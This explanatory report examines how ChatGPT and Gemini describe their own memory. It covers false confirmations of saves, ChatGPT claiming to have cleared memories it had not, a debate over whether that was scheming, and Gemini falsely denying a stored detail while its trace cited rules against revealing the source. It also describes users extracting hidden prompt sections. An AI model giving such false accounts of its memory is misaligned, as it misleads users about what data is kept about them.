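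ChatGPT had no information to support either answer. The bio description doesn't mention storage limits, policy changes or priorities among notes, and the prompt doesn't normally contain OpenAI's records of faults. The user had complained about a failed save, and the model produced the sort of explanation that usually follows such a complaint. Forum users then shared these answers as evidence. ChatGPT wrote part of one long, widely liked bug report, and the user who posted it left in a finding about which notes the system favored while admitting to being unsure that it was correct.

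### Why the forum can't give a failure rate

The forum reports don't show how often saves fail, because they give neither the total number of failed saves nor the number of attempts. People whose notes are saved seldom start a thread. People who trust the label and never open the settings list don't know that anything went wrong, so some failures also go unreported. One user posted the same account, with the same later corrections, in two threads, so some reports count twice. Others may describe a full memory or a temporary chat, in which ChatGPT doesn't save notes.

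The posts also cluster around particular faults, so a rate from May 2025 would be a poor guide to August of that year. The nearest thing to a measurement is the paragraph that ChatGPT saved about once in 20 attempts, but that was one text on one account in a bad week. The threads do show that false confirmations happened on many accounts, and that the label could be wrong, as the model's reply could.

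### What ChatGPT saves without being asked

Dash, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *The Algorithmic Self-Portrait*, studied saves that appeared to work. The General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the European Union's privacy law, entitles people to a copy of the personal data a company holds on them. The researchers recruited regular ChatGPT users through Prolific, a site for paid research participants, and these users requested their ChatGPT histories under the GDPR and donated them. Each had at least 100 conversations and 90 days of active use. The analysis covers 80 people, mostly men and mostly under 45, nearly all from the United States and Europe.

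The exported histories include the messages between the model and its tools. Dash and colleagues searched them for the line "model set context updated" and traced each result back to the note ChatGPT had sent to bio and the user's message before it. They found 2,050 notes from 65 of the 80 people, in 1,058 conversations containing 22,971 user messages. Even in conversations where ChatGPT saved something, it wrote only about one note for every eleven user messages.

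This method leaves out any call that didn't return the success line, so it can't provide the missing failure rate. It also takes the text of each note from the model's message rather than from the settings list, so it would have recorded a note about the cats for the user who has two.

To see who had initiated each save, the researchers searched the users' messages for terms such as "remember", "store", "add to memory" and "forget". Only 84 of the 2,050 notes (4.1%) followed such a request. The search detected no request for the other 96%, but it would miss requests worded differently. The paper's example search terms are also all in English, while 30 of the 65 people with notes wrote mainly in other languages. Even if the search missed four out of every five requests, about 80% of the notes would still have been saved without one.

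The "strong cues" on which OpenAI says saved memories depended were, in the donated histories, usually no more than ordinary remarks.

#### Accuracy

Most of the notes were faithful to what the user had written. Dash and colleagues had OpenAI's GPT-4o rate each one from 1 (unsupported or contradicted) to 5 (directly stated), using the user's messages and earlier notes as evidence. It rated 77% of the notes as stated or paraphrased, 14% as logical inferences, 5% as weakly supported and 4% as unsupported. Two of the researchers checked 50 notes by hand and agreed with the model's ratings about 94% of the time. Some of the unsupported notes were probably correct, because they came from uploaded files that GPT-4o didn't have access to.

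The paper's summary also describes 84% of the notes as "directly grounded" in what users wrote. But by the paper's definition, this figure measures how many of a note's words occur somewhere in the user's whole history, including earlier notes. The overlap falls to 47% when notes are compared only with the message that triggered the save.

In the weakly supported notes, ChatGPT inferred more than users had said. When a user asked for "bands like Nirvana", it noted that they liked Nirvana, which is a fair guess. Another user asked it to give somebody a more interesting occupation than travel writer, and it recorded the new occupation as a fact about that person.

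#### Sensitivity

GPT-4o also sorted the notes by the GDPR's definitions. It labeled 28% of them as containing personal data, such as names or details of a person's economic situation, and 7% as containing data from the law's specially protected categories. Health was the most common protected category, and 35% of participants had health information in their notes. In a separate analysis, 52% of the notes described the user's state of mind, most often something they wanted. The legal labels are the less reliable of the two measurements. In a sample of 100, GPT-4o's labels matched the researchers' only 74% of the time, while the researchers agreed with each other 88% of the time.

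OpenAI says in its documentation that it trains ChatGPT not to save sensitive information unless the user asks. Dash and colleagues don't report how many of the sensitive notes followed a request. About 140 of the 2,050 notes (7%) were sensitive, and the researchers detected only 84 requests of any kind. Even if every request had concerned a protected category, more than 50 of the sensitive notes would have had no detected request. The true number could be lower if GPT-4o mislabeled some notes or the search missed some requests.

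#### "I only remember what you ask me to"

If a user asks how ChatGPT's memory works and it answers that it saves details only when asked, the answer is false. OpenAI has long stated on its help page that ChatGPT may save useful details without a request, and nearly all the memories in the donated histories were saved that way. During the 2025 faults, at least one user told ChatGPT to save nothing unless specifically asked, but it kept trying to save a note after every message.

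A model could spot the error from its prompt, because under the bio description it can write whatever it wants to remember, with no mention of a request from the user. The stored notes are less help. In the descriptions and examples that users have extracted, notes aren't marked as requested or unrequested, so the model can read that a user is a Python programmer with a Mac, but not whether the user asked it to remember that.

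Someone who believes the sentence and has never asked ChatGPT to remember anything will expect the list in settings to be empty and have no reason to open it. In the study, 40 of the 65 people with notes had never made a request that the search could detect. Most messages produced no note, so it would also have been wrong to say that ChatGPT's saved memories include everything a user tells it. An accurate answer would be that ChatGPT saves some details on request and others on its own initiative, and that the user can check them in settings. That answer is incomplete for people who have moved to the newer memory, where a summary drawn from past chats has replaced the list of individual notes, which OpenAI now labels "legacy".

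## ChatGPT's use of past chats: false denials and false claims of deletion

For its first year, ChatGPT's memory was a list of notes that users could open in the settings. The list sometimes held the wrong notes, but users could check ChatGPT's replies about its memory against it. On April 10, 2025, OpenAI added a second form of memory, with a separate switch and no list for users to read.

### What changed in April 2025

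In its update that day, OpenAI wrote that ChatGPT would now reference all of a user's past conversations, and that memory "now works in two ways". OpenAI kept saved memories and added "chat history", which it described as insights that ChatGPT gathers from past chats to improve later ones. People who had already opted out of memory stayed opted out. According to Neowin's *ChatGPT gets big memory upgrade*, the feature went to Plus and Pro subscribers, except in several regions, including the European Economic Area and the UK. In a forum thread about the launch, *ChatGPT can now reference all past conversations* (2025), a user in the Czech Republic wanted to pay for Plus just to get the feature, then noticed that it wasn't available there.

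Many people took "all past conversations" to mean that ChatGPT could look any of them up. Willison first guessed that it searched old chats. Security researcher Johann Rehberger had been sure of this too, and tested it for Embrace The Red's *How ChatGPT Remembers You*. He asked ChatGPT three times about one-off conversations on very specific topics from about a year earlier, and it couldn't recall them. He concluded that ChatGPT built a profile of the user, kept a record of recent chats, and put both in the prompt. OpenAI has since described the April 2025 feature as the first version of its background "dreaming" process, which fits his findings.

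Any past conversation might have contributed to the profile, but ChatGPT couldn't retrieve a particular one. If a user asked about a recipe from the previous spring, ChatGPT could reply that it had no record of it. That reply would contradict the announcement but accurately describe what was in the prompt.

### What the prompt contained

Rehberger got ChatGPT to print its prompt section by section, using the o3 model, and checked the results on two accounts.

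| Heading in the prompt | What it contained | Could the user open it in settings? |
|---|---|---|
| Model Set Context | Saved memories, each with a date | Yes |
| Assistant Response Preferences | 15 entries on how the user likes replies | No |
| Notable Past Conversation Topic Highlights | 8 summaries of long-running interests, going back to 2023 | No |
| Helpful User Insights | 14 facts, such as name, city and profession | No |
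| Recent Conversation Content | About 40 recent chats, each with a time, a short label and everything the user had typed | No, though the chats themselves were in the user's history |
| User Interaction Metadata | Up to 17 entries on device, plan, account age and habits | No |

The record of recent chats left out ChatGPT's own replies. Rehberger suspected that including them would take up too much space and create a security risk. The insights section for a second account, which he had barely used until a few weeks before, contained only "Nothing yet."

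In *I really don't like ChatGPT's new memory dossier*, Willison (2025) used a prompt shared by another user to print his own profile. It listed his location as Half Moon Bay, California, and noted that he had mentioned the town when discussing local elections, restaurants and pelicans. Long paragraphs covered his work with databases and his interest in the energy use of AI models, and the profile also noted that he sometimes asked for personas such as "a highly dramatic pelican". The metadata included the age of his account (237 weeks) and classed 30 of his last 121 messages as good interaction quality and 9 as bad. Not all the numbers were reliable, since one line counted two active days in the last one day.

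This is good evidence, although the model copied the text itself and models make copying mistakes. Rehberger saw ChatGPT move facts from the lower sections into the list of saved memories while printing its prompt. But a model could hardly have guessed the version number of Willison's phone app or the age of his account, so those details almost certainly came from the prompt.

Willison objected mainly to losing control. He could browse the saved notes and delete any that didn't help, but he could see the profile only by coaxing the model to print it, and he couldn't correct or remove a line. The profile also affected his chats in ways he didn't expect. When he asked ChatGPT to add a pelican costume to a photo of his dog, the picture came back with a large sign reading "Half Moon Bay". In another experiment, he was testing whether the o3 model could work out where a photo had been taken, but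 had to start again when he realized that ChatGPT could already tell his location from earlier chats.

When he asked about the sign, ChatGPT said that it had wanted to match the setting of the photo and that he had mentioned being in Half Moon Bay before. The second claim was correct, because the town was in the prompt. An assistant can describe its memory accurately when the relevant text is in its prompt. The town's name is the most likely reason for the sign, though the model can't observe whether it was the cause.

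### One word for two stores

After April 2025, the question "Do you have any memories of me?" could refer to ChatGPT's saved memories or to its use of past chats. If a user had no saved memories but had left chat history on, ChatGPT could reply that it had no memories stored about her. That would be accurate about the saved list but false in the sense she probably meant, since the prompt might contain her profession, her city and text from her recent chats. Similarly, if a user deleted her saved memories and ChatGPT still knew her city in a new chat, she would conclude that the deletion had failed, although it had worked on the saved list, the only store it applied to.

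The settings allow three combinations, because chat history can't run without saved memories:

| Saved memories | Chat history | What a new chat could draw on |
|---|---|---|
| On | On | The notes, the profile and recent chats |
| On | Off | The notes |
| Off | Off | Neither |

Whether "I can't see our earlier conversations" and "I remember you" are true depends on which row of the table applies. In the middle row, "I remember you" is true only if there are notes. In August 2025 OpenAI added a further case, project-only memory, which lets chats in a project draw on each other but not on anything outside it.

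In the forum thread on the launch, one participant relied on an AI's account of how ChatGPT's memory worked, and another replied that "having an AI argue for you with false premises" was a good way to get flagged by moderators. The correction, in *ChatGPT can now reference all past conversations*, described the two kinds of memory accurately and added that only paying users had the chat history feature. That was true at the time, but OpenAI began giving free users a lighter version on June 3, 2025.

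ChatGPT probably had less information about chat-history memory than the forum's users did. The prompt that Rehberger printed, dated April 30, 2025, gave the model's knowledge cutoff, the date its training text ends, as June 2024. Saved memories had launched two months before the cutoff, but chat-history memory arrived ten months after it. Unless OpenAI added a description in later training or in the prompt, the model had no information about the new feature. When Willison asked ChatGPT how to opt out of it, it couldn't tell him. He suggested that companies detect such questions and answer them from the user manual, though he thought they would have to write a better manual first.

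### A denial about the past

In 2025, a chemical engineer wrote on OpenAI's developer forum that ChatGPT had suddenly stopped remembering anything outside the current thread, though the old threads were still in the user's history. It used to remember code it had helped with, and had once surprised the user by asking how a clock they had worked on the week before was running. When the user asked about the change, ChatGPT replied that it didn't recall ever being able to see past threads, so it could offer no suggestion.

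It isn't clear what changed. The remark about the clock may have come from a saved note that later disappeared, or from chat history on an account that then lost the feature. A setting could also have been switched off. The cause matters less than the model's answer, because in any of these cases the model would have been unable to remember its earlier abilities.

A model can learn about its own abilities from its weights or its prompt. The weights were fixed before this user's account had any particular settings. The prompt describes the current setup. When ChatGPT asked about the clock, its prompt contained something about the clock, but the software built that prompt for that one reply. Nothing in it carries over to a later chat unless a memory feature saves it, and the memory features store facts about the user, not a history of which tools and settings the model had.

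Even a working chat-history memory would have been little help. In the version Rehberger examined, the record of recent chats included what users typed but not what ChatGPT wrote, so it would not have contained ChatGPT's question about the clock. ChatGPT could have inferred the lost ability only if the user had typed something about it, such as "How did you know about the clock?"

The stroke comparison is misleading because a person who loses an ability usually remembers using it, whereas ChatGPT never had such a record. Its denial is more like a new employee saying "I don't recall this office ever having a second printer", which is true but doesn't help establish whether the office had one.

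Let H be the hypothesis that ChatGPT could once see past threads, and let S be its statement that it doesn't recall being able to. Bayes' rule, which gives the effect of new evidence on a belief, is:

```
P(H | S) / P(not H | S)  =  [ P(S | H) / P(S | not H) ]  ×  P(H) / P(not H)
```

The term in square brackets measures how strongly S favors H over its opposite. If nothing about earlier settings reaches the prompt, the model reads the same text whether H is true or false, so it is equally likely to write S in both cases. The term then equals 1, and the odds of H don't change. ChatGPT's answer therefore gives the user no reason to doubt their own memory of the clock, which remains the best evidence available.

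The reply wasn't a lie either, since the prompt probably contained nothing that contradicted it. But the word "recall" was misleading because it implies that ChatGPT would remember the ability if it had ever had it, and the user took the reply as a firsthand account. A better answer would have been that the current chat contains nothing from earlier ones, that the model can't tell whether earlier chats were different, and that the user can check the memory settings.

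If memory was off or unavailable at that moment, ChatGPT was wrong only in what it implied about the past. If chat history was on, its denial was also false about the present.

### The memories that ChatGPT claimed to have cleared

In *ChatGPT deceives users that it's cleared its memory when it hasn't*, a post on the discussion site LessWrong, d_el_ez (2025) described asking ChatGPT to clear its memories of the author. The interface indicated that ChatGPT had called its memory tool, and ChatGPT said the memories were gone. When asked to list what it remembered, it listed nothing. After more prompting, it gave eleven examples of memories it "might collect", seven of which matched real entries. The settings page still showed all the memories, and in a new chat ChatGPT correctly reported having them.

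The author attributed this to scheming, in which a model secretly pursues a goal of its own. In this account, ChatGPT judged the memories too valuable to delete, told the user it had deleted them, and used its record of past sessions to keep up the lie. The author admitted that the evidence wasn't foolproof.

Commenters offered other explanations. ChristianKl listed three possibilities: ChatGPT tried to delete the memories, failed and didn't notice; it never tried but reported success; or it and the user meant different things by "memories". He thought only the second looked like scheming. Knight Lee suggested that ChatGPT was continuing a scene in which, after an assistant says it has cleared its memory, the most natural next line is for it to remember nothing, even if the facts are clearly visible in the prompt. He compared this with Gemini, which had once assured him that it was using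 "internal high-precision arithmetic" and then gave a close but wrong answer to a multiplication.

These accounts address different questions, so they conflict less than they appear to. ChristianKl offers possible reasons the notes survived, while Knight Lee offers a possible reason ChatGPT then listed nothing. A failed call followed by a scene in which the assistant has forgotten everything would produce what the author saw.

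A log of the model's input and output would separate most of them:

| Explanation | What the log would contain |
|---|---|
| The call failed | A request to delete the notes, followed by an error, or by a success line with the stored notes unchanged |
| ChatGPT never tried | No request to delete anything, perhaps only a message that added a new note |
| A misunderstanding | A request or reply about something other than the saved notes, such as the current chat |
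| ChatGPT continued the scene | The notes still in the prompt when ChatGPT wrote that it had none |

The indicator in the interface suggests that ChatGPT made a call, but it doesn't show what the call contained. The indicator appears when ChatGPT adds a note, so ChatGPT may have only stored a note that the user wanted the memories cleared.

The log would also show whether the notes stayed in the prompt throughout the chat. Some users' experience with the memory switch suggests that the software copies them in only when a chat begins. If so, ChatGPT would still have had the old notes in its prompt after a successful deletion, and the seven matching examples would not show whether the deletion worked. The evidence of whether it worked comes from the settings page and the new chat.

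ChatGPT also told the author that "you cleared your memories on 5/17", which the author took as a sign that it was using session records it was concealing. The date could have come from ChatGPT's prompt, which includes the current date, dated saved notes, and a record of recent chats with their times and the user's messages. Embrace The Red describes a similar case in which Rehberger hadn't tried to delete anything. When he asked for an overview of the prompt, ChatGPT reported "3 memory-wipe events", which had never happened. He thought it had inferred them from recent chats in which he discussed memory.

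Scheming is harder to test because a log of tool calls doesn't record motives, but it fits the author's observations poorly. ChatGPT offered the seven facts as examples, which makes little sense if it was trying to hide them, and its denial ended with the chat. To keep a secret across chats, it would have needed somewhere to write itself a reminder. The author proposed the session record, but that consisted almost entirely of the user's own words.

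The author answered Knight Lee that all scheming reduces to prediction at some level, and that one shouldn't assume in advance that scheming is very improbable. That is fair, but it applies to every false statement a model makes. Knight Lee accepted the point about probability and added a less dramatic explanation that still involves more than an innocent error: training rewards replies that users like, so a model that can't carry out a deletion may have learned that users like being told it did.

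Roger Dearnaley, who had worked at You.com, an AI search company with its own earlier memory feature, asked whether the author had dealt with both of ChatGPT's memory features. The author tried again with saved memories on and chat history off. ChatGPT again said it had no memories, but it mentioned a "software engineer in climate tech", which was too specific to be a guess, though not quite accurate. After the author switched memory off and on again, ChatGPT said it had no memories and behaved that way, even in new chats. The author suspected a slow update or a caching fault and described the results as noisy. The leak with chat history off weakens the theory that session records were essential to the deception.

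You.com had avoided the problem more simply, by making users clear their memories in the settings instead of asking the assistant to do it. They could also rewrite individual notes there.

### What deletion removes under OpenAI's rules

OpenAI does let users ask ChatGPT to forget a saved memory, so the LessWrong author's request was a normal one. What a deletion removes depends on the control, as the company's current help pages set out:

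| What the user does | What goes | What stays |
|---|---|---|
| Deletes a chat | The chat, from the account at once and from OpenAI's systems within 30 days | Any saved memory made from it, and files saved separately |
| Deletes a saved memory | The note, for future personalization | Mentions of the fact in past chats, and possibly a log for up to 30 days |
| Turns off chat history | What ChatGPT derived from past chats, within 30 days | The chats and the saved memories |
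| Turns off saved memories | Use of the notes, and chat history along with it | The notes |
| Archives a chat | Nothing | The chat, on the same terms as before |
| Chooses "Don't mention this again" | Some future references to the fact | The source of the fact |

No single action removes a fact completely. OpenAI tells users to delete the saved memory and the chat where they first shared it, then check the memory summary, other chats (including archived ones), saved files and connected apps such as Gmail. Willison concluded in 2025 that archiving a conversation would keep it from influencing later ones, so either the rule has changed or archiving never did this reliably. OpenAI adds that deletions can take time to spread through its systems, so a check within a few minutes of a deletion, such as the LessWrong author's, is inconclusive. A delay wouldn't explain why ChatGPT claimed that the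 notes were already gone, though.

According to OpenAI's *Chat and file retention in ChatGPT*, the company may keep a deleted chat for longer than 30 days if security or legal obligations require it, or if it has already unlinked the chat from the account. The legal exception applied for part of 2025. According to OpenAI's *How we’re responding to The New York Times’ data demands* (2025), a court order in the newspaper's lawsuit against the company required it to keep consumer chats indefinitely, including ones that users had deleted. That obligation ended on September 26, 2025, but in October OpenAI was still storing a limited set of data from April to September, which only a small legal and security team could access.

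The LessWrong exchange took place during those months, so a promise that no copy remained might have been false even if ChatGPT had deleted everything it was asked to and the user had also deleted the chats. ChatGPT had no way to know this, because court orders don't appear in its prompt and the newspaper's demand came after its training text ended.

### A false fact planted in three assistants

In 2026 a technology journalist tested forgetting more methodically by telling ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini the same lie. While planning a trip with each, she mentioned in passing that her favorite author was Carley Fortune. By then ChatGPT showed users a readable summary of its memory, and Fortune's name appeared there. Claude added the name under a heading for reading. Gemini had no page where she could check. In new chats, all three named Fortune as her favorite author.

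She then told each assistant that this was wrong, and asked again in a new chat:

| | ChatGPT | Claude | Gemini |
|---|---|---|---|
| After one casual correction | Still named Fortune | Still named Fortune | Said it had no favorite on file, and that it wasn't Fortune |
| After blunt, repeated corrections | Said it had no favorite on file | Said it had no favorite on file | Not needed |
| What the settings showed | Fortune was still the favorite | A line that Fortune was not the favorite | Nothing to inspect |

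ChatGPT's reply no longer matched its stored summary. When the journalist deleted the chats that mentioned Fortune, ChatGPT went back to naming her. The main source left was the summary, which still contained the lie, so the correct answers had evidently come from the chats in which the journalist had corrected it.

ChatGPT's answer, "No favorite on file", was the one she wanted, but it was a false statement about its memory. A user who stopped there would have thought the lie was gone. A user who then deleted the old chats, which is half of what OpenAI advises, would have removed the correction and brought the lie back. The summary changed only after several explicit corrections in separate chats.

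She could have edited the summary directly, but didn't because most people correct an assistant by talking to it. She tested one fact on one account per product and didn't see the prompts, so another run could well go differently. Her test answers a question that the LessWrong report left open, because an outside check showed that ChatGPT's two stores contradicted each other. Only one store had taken in the correction, which is enough to explain the contradiction without a hidden motive.

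### The 2026 redesign

The readable summary came with a redesign that OpenAI announced on June 4, 2026, in a post reproduced in Thurrott's *OpenAI is improving how ChatGPT’s memory works*. OpenAI said that saved memories relied on users to update them and could contradict one another. It also conceded that the dreaming process had never been good enough to work alone. OpenAI intended the new version, Dreaming V3, to do so. It revises what it has stored as time passes, so that "You're going to Singapore in July" becomes a statement that the user went there in July 2026.

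OpenAI tested each generation on whether ChatGPT recalled facts, followed preferences and kept up with the passage of time. Windows Report's *OpenAI Upgrades ChatGPT Memory With Smarter Recall and Better Personalization* gives the scores:

| Test | 2025 system | 2026 system |
|---|---|---|
| Recalling facts | 67.9% | 82.8% |
| Following preferences | 55.3% | 71.3% |
| Staying accurate over time | 52.2% | 75.1% |

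These are OpenAI's own tests, and it published only examples of the kind of question they contain, so the scores are most useful for comparing its systems. Even so, the new system failed to use a known fact about one time in six, so when an assistant says "You haven't told me that," the user may already have told it.

The redesign addressed some of Willison's complaints. Users can now read a summary and type corrections into it. The Decoder's *ChatGPT now saves narrative dossiers about you* described two controls for individual entries at launch, "Make a correction" and "Don't mention this again", neither of which deletes a source. Tech Dev Notes' *Memory summary controls added* (2026), an entry in a log of changes to the ChatGPT website, reports that on June 12 users gained a way to delete individual memories. ChatGPT may also list sources, such as a past chat or a file, below a personalized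 reply. If this feature had existed in 2025, the picture of the dog might have come with a link to the chats about Half Moon Bay. OpenAI warns that the list may not include every factor that shaped a reply.

The changes of 2025 and 2026 turned a series of correct descriptions into wrong ones:

| What ChatGPT might tell a user | When the design made it true | What made it false |
|---|---|---|
| "I can't see your other chats." | Until April 10, 2025 for Plus and Pro, June 3 for free users | Chat-history memory |
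| "Your saved memories list shows everything I remember." | Until the same dates | A profile that the list left out |
| "Only paying users have chat history." | April 10 to June 3, 2025 | The lighter version for free users |
| "You can't view what I've learned from past chats." | April 2025 to June 2026 | The memory summary |
| "What I've remembered stays the same until you delete it." | For saved memories | Background revision in the redesign |

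ChatGPT can now make the opposite error too, for example by saying "You can read everything I remember in the memory summary." OpenAI says that the summary leaves out details that are less relevant or unsuitable for it. ChatGPT also can't promise that nothing from a chat will carry over just because it hasn't saved anything itself. The background process works from the conversation, and the model writing the reply doesn't control what that process takes.

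A description of ChatGPT's memory can also be right for one user and wrong for another on the same day. Where OpenAI offers the choice, users can return to the old list of saved memories and later switch back to the new system. In ChatGPT for Healthcare, the new system is off unless an administrator makes it available. Even a model trained on descriptions of both designs would need information in its prompt to identify which one an account uses.

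## Gemini's denial of a memory it had just used

In late 2025, Google's Gemini mentioned a detail from a developer's earlier chats, then falsely denied having that memory. When ChatGPT described its memory wrongly, its prompt often lacked the facts it needed, but Gemini's prompt almost certainly contained the detail because Gemini had just mentioned it. The evidence suggests that instructions about what Gemini could disclose led to the denial.

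### The Alembic exchange

In *Developer Discovers Google Gemini Accessing Personal Context Data*, JakaJancar describes asking Gemini "a pretty basic developer question". At the end of an otherwise unremarkable answer, Gemini mentioned that he had previously used Alembic, a tool for managing changes to a database's structure.

He asked Gemini about the remark. According to the summary of his post, Gemini denied having access to personal information. He commented, "Ok, maybe not yet." Then he clicked "Show thinking" and opened the thinking trace for the denial, which included the sentence "I cannot divulge the source of my knowledge or confirm/deny its existence". According to the trace, the reply should "acknowledge only the information from the current conversation" and offer an apologetic explanation.

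The post appeared around November 18, 2025, judging from its discussion on Hacker News, a programmers' forum. In early February 2026, frontpage, a site that copies Hacker News threads, listed the discussion as two months old. Some commenters also had trouble opening the post because of a failure at Cloudflare, an internet services company that had a major outage on November 18.

The evidence comes from one conversation on one account, and nobody in the discussion reported reproducing it. Two commenters quoted the same sentence from the trace, so its wording is probably accurate.

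Gemini's reply went further than the plan in its trace. Neither confirming nor denying a source, as the trace planned, withholds information without stating anything false, but the reply was a false denial. This matters because "I can't tell you where that came from" gives the user a reason to check the settings, while a denial suggests there is nothing to find.

### A feature that Google had announced

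JakaJancar's headline accused Gemini of using his data "and then covering it up". On Hacker News, the commenter gruez replied that Google wasn't hiding the feature, and linked to the company's announcement and help page. Google had announced in August 2025 that Gemini would learn from past chats, so that using it would feel like working with "a partner who's already up to speed". Android Central's *Gemini app's 'personal context' uses your old chats for future, personalized answers* told readers that they could turn the feature off.

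JakaJancar accepted this and answered that he hadn't meant to accuse Google of a cover-up, "but Gemini in this specific conversation clearly was". He had learned about the feature by then and called it great.

The announcement is a good defence of the company, but it doesn't make the reply more accurate. People who have read about a feature have less need to ask the assistant about it. JakaJancar evidently hadn't, and Gemini's answer would have left him believing that the feature didn't exist.

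It is unclear whether he had memory switched on. One commenter, 827a, guessed that it was off and that Google's software had sent his data to the model anyway, with an instruction not to use it. gruez objected that nothing in the post indicated this. The setting was on by default, and a person who hadn't heard of it would have had no reason to turn it off. But Google didn't offer the feature on work accounts, which is why 827a couldn't find the switch, or to users in the European Economic Area, Switzerland or the UK. Google had begun with its 2.5 Pro model in a few countries, then extended the setting to others, including Canada.

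Memory was therefore probably on. If it was off, Google's software also had a privacy fault. Either way, the denial was false, because the detail had reached the model.

Gemini correctly stated that the programmer had used Alembic before, and its trace referred to a source that Gemini couldn't name. Both are evidence against the remaining possibility, a lucky guess, although Alembic is common enough that a model could easily recommend it to a programmer who had never used it.

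### What another user got Gemini to print

In the same discussion, a commenter called spijdar posted excerpts from a part of Gemini's prompt named user_context. They came from spijdar's own account. The text had several parts, with different rules for using them:

| Part | What it contained | How the model could use it |
|---|---|---|
| Recent conversations | Raw text that the user had typed in unrelated chats | It must not quote the text, summarize it or use it to justify a reply |
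| User summary | An introduction to what follows, describing a summary of the past year's conversations that Google's software updates outside the chat | Background on the user's interests and regular activities |
| Draft | A numbered list of facts, each with the user's words, a date and two labels | Internal only |
| Analysis | Notes on which facts to discard, including conversations about mental health crises | Internal only |
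| Refined facts | What remained after the analysis | In replies, if the user asked for background or mentioned user_context by name |

One entry in the draft recorded that the user wanted to install the NetBSD operating system on a small computer, and quoted the October 9, 2025 message where they mentioned it. The two labels marked whether an entry was a request to redact something and whether it was prohibited. Under the rule for refined facts, a question such as "What do you know about me?" would probably let Gemini use them.

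Google is not known to have confirmed this text, and parts of it could be invented. When spijdar tried again a few hours later, Gemini refused, comparing the hidden material to a kitchen's prep notes and the permitted part to the final menu. The personal facts are the best-supported part, because spijdar could compare them with real conversations. The text ran to almost 3,000 words and included more than 30 detailed facts going back months. A model could more easily have invented the rules, because language models are trained on many published system prompts and can imitate the style. JakaJancar's trace gives the rules some independent support, since it also mentions a source that the model is not allowed to reveal.

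spijdar couldn't see why Google would send the model so much text only to forbid its use. The prompt included details as ordinary as a root canal, because spijdar had once asked about a material the dentist used. One possible explanation is a careless handover between two models. "Draft, analyze, refine" reads like the working steps of a model that writes the summary, and Google's software may have copied that model's whole output into the prompt, notes included. This is a guess, but it would explain why the prompt contained both the discarded facts and the reasons for discarding them.

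### Where the rules conflict with an honest answer

Suppose the text is genuine and JakaJancar's prompt had the same rules. His opening question didn't ask for anything about his background, so Gemini broke the rules as soon as it mentioned Alembic. When he asked about the remark, an open answer would have broken them again by citing his past chats. Other ordinary questions run into the same difficulty:

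| Question from the user | Reply that follows the rules | What the reply leaves out |
|---|---|---|
| "How did you know I used Alembic?" | No mention of past chats | The fact came from an earlier conversation |
| "What do you know about me?" | The refined facts | The prompt also holds a longer list, with discarded and prohibited entries |
| "What did I tell you about my root canal?", after a request to forget it | A refusal that cites "a prior user instruction" | The root canal may still be in the prompt |

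Gemini could have followed the rules spijdar quoted without saying anything false. For example, it could have told JakaJancar that it couldn't discuss where the detail came from. The rules explain why Gemini didn't name the source, but they don't fully explain the denial.

### Requests to forget that stay in the prompt

According to the rules for recent conversations, the raw text may contain "BINDING COMMANDS to forget information". The model must treat the topic of such a command as permanently closed, even if the user raises it again. It must refuse in general terms, without repeating the information or the request to forget it.

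A ban on repeating information is only necessary if the model may still receive that information. If a user asked Gemini to forget a diagnosis, the software would, by spijdar's account of the design, still send the model both the diagnosis and the request. The user might see Gemini refuse to discuss the diagnosis later and conclude that it had been deleted. Asking about a forbidden subject could also add to the record. After spijdar asked Gemini what it could conclude about their mental health from past chats, an entry appeared in the draft saying that the user had asked, with a label marking it as prohibited.

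gruez thought this was too much to infer from a few lines. The text doesn't mention deletion, and the redaction label could mark something else, such as facts too embarrassing to bring up. He suggested a better test, which was to delete the material through Google's activity page and see whether it remained in the prompt. Nobody in the discussion reported trying it. Another commenter pointed out that Gemini might have more than one way of removing things. spijdar replied that Google's controls let users delete whole conversations or turn memory off, but not remove a single detail that had come up in several chats. For that, they had to ask Gemini.

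Storing a request to forget a fact is useful because the software that summarizes a user's old chats could otherwise pick the fact up again the next day. Without a stored request, ChatGPT went back to the planted favorite author after the journalist deleted the chats containing her corrections. Gemini's corrected answer to her named the rejected author, so that name must still have been in its prompt.

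According to the text spijdar posted, the software updates the summary when a user deletes conversations or explicitly asks for a change. The commands in the recent conversations might therefore apply only until the next update. But the draft contained facts from months back and still had a label for redaction requests, so some record of the requests seems to last longer.

Either way, "I've forgotten that" is a poor description of the mechanism. "I won't bring that up again" would be accurate, and the user could then decide whether to delete the chats as well.

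### Why Gemini might have denied it

Google may have had a sound reason for telling Gemini not to mention its stored facts. The commenter gruez imagined asking what to feed a dog and getting an answer that cited the user_context entry recording that the dog was a husky. Others noted that someone could be looking over the user's shoulder when Gemini brings up a history of suicidal thoughts, or that the user might paste the reply into a message to a colleague. These are good reasons not to mention a source unprompted, but they hardly apply when the user asks for it.

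A rule like this could also fail if the model applied it too literally. Another commenter, roywiggins, suggested that Google might have told Gemini never to mention user_context unless the user brought it up. JakaJancar had asked only about Gemini's previous reply, so technically he hadn't. The text from spijdar's account has almost the same condition. It allows the refined facts when the user asks for background or names user_context. A user has no way of knowing that name. Even someone who had read the help page might not have used it, because Google called the feature "Personal context" at the time.

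mpoteat blamed contradictory instructions. In this account, the model must not refer to memory unless asked and must not reveal that memory exists, but the stored facts are in the prompt and will influence the answer anyway. Pulipaka and colleagues' tests support the last point, since stored facts often affected answers on unrelated subjects. The contradiction explains how Gemini got into difficulty but not why it chose a denial over a refusal.

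Another commenter thought JakaJancar's question had set up a scene in which Gemini seemed to have been caught spying, and that the natural way to continue the story was with more concealment. Knight Lee had explained ChatGPT's false claim of deletion in much the same way. This explanation is possible, but the trace refers mainly to rules, which is weak evidence against it.

Google's general instruction to keep the system prompt secret may also have contributed. Gemini prompts that users published in 2026 include a rule against revealing or discussing the model's instructions. If the memory block sits among those instructions, the model could easily treat the user's own data as secret too. When spijdar asked for the user_context again, the trace for the refusal included a ban on sharing "internal processes or context", which groups the instructions with the user's data.

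The literal reading fits the evidence best. It explains why Gemini treated a direct question as though nobody had asked, and it matches both the trace and the extracted condition. But it depends on JakaJancar's prompt containing roughly the same rule as spijdar's, which nobody has shown.

### What the thinking trace can show

Much of the discussion was about whether the trace proved that Gemini had lied. mpoteat wrote that the model had told the user something it knew to be false. Others answered that the trace is text the model generates in the same way as the reply. The trace can still improve the answer, because the model reads it before writing the rest.

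MattGaiser, a commenter who found these traces often nonsensical, gave the example of asking an assistant why a rabbit kept returning to the same spot on his lawn. The trace described "a fluffy new resident" that had "taken a keen interest in my lawn", as if the user's situation were the model's own.

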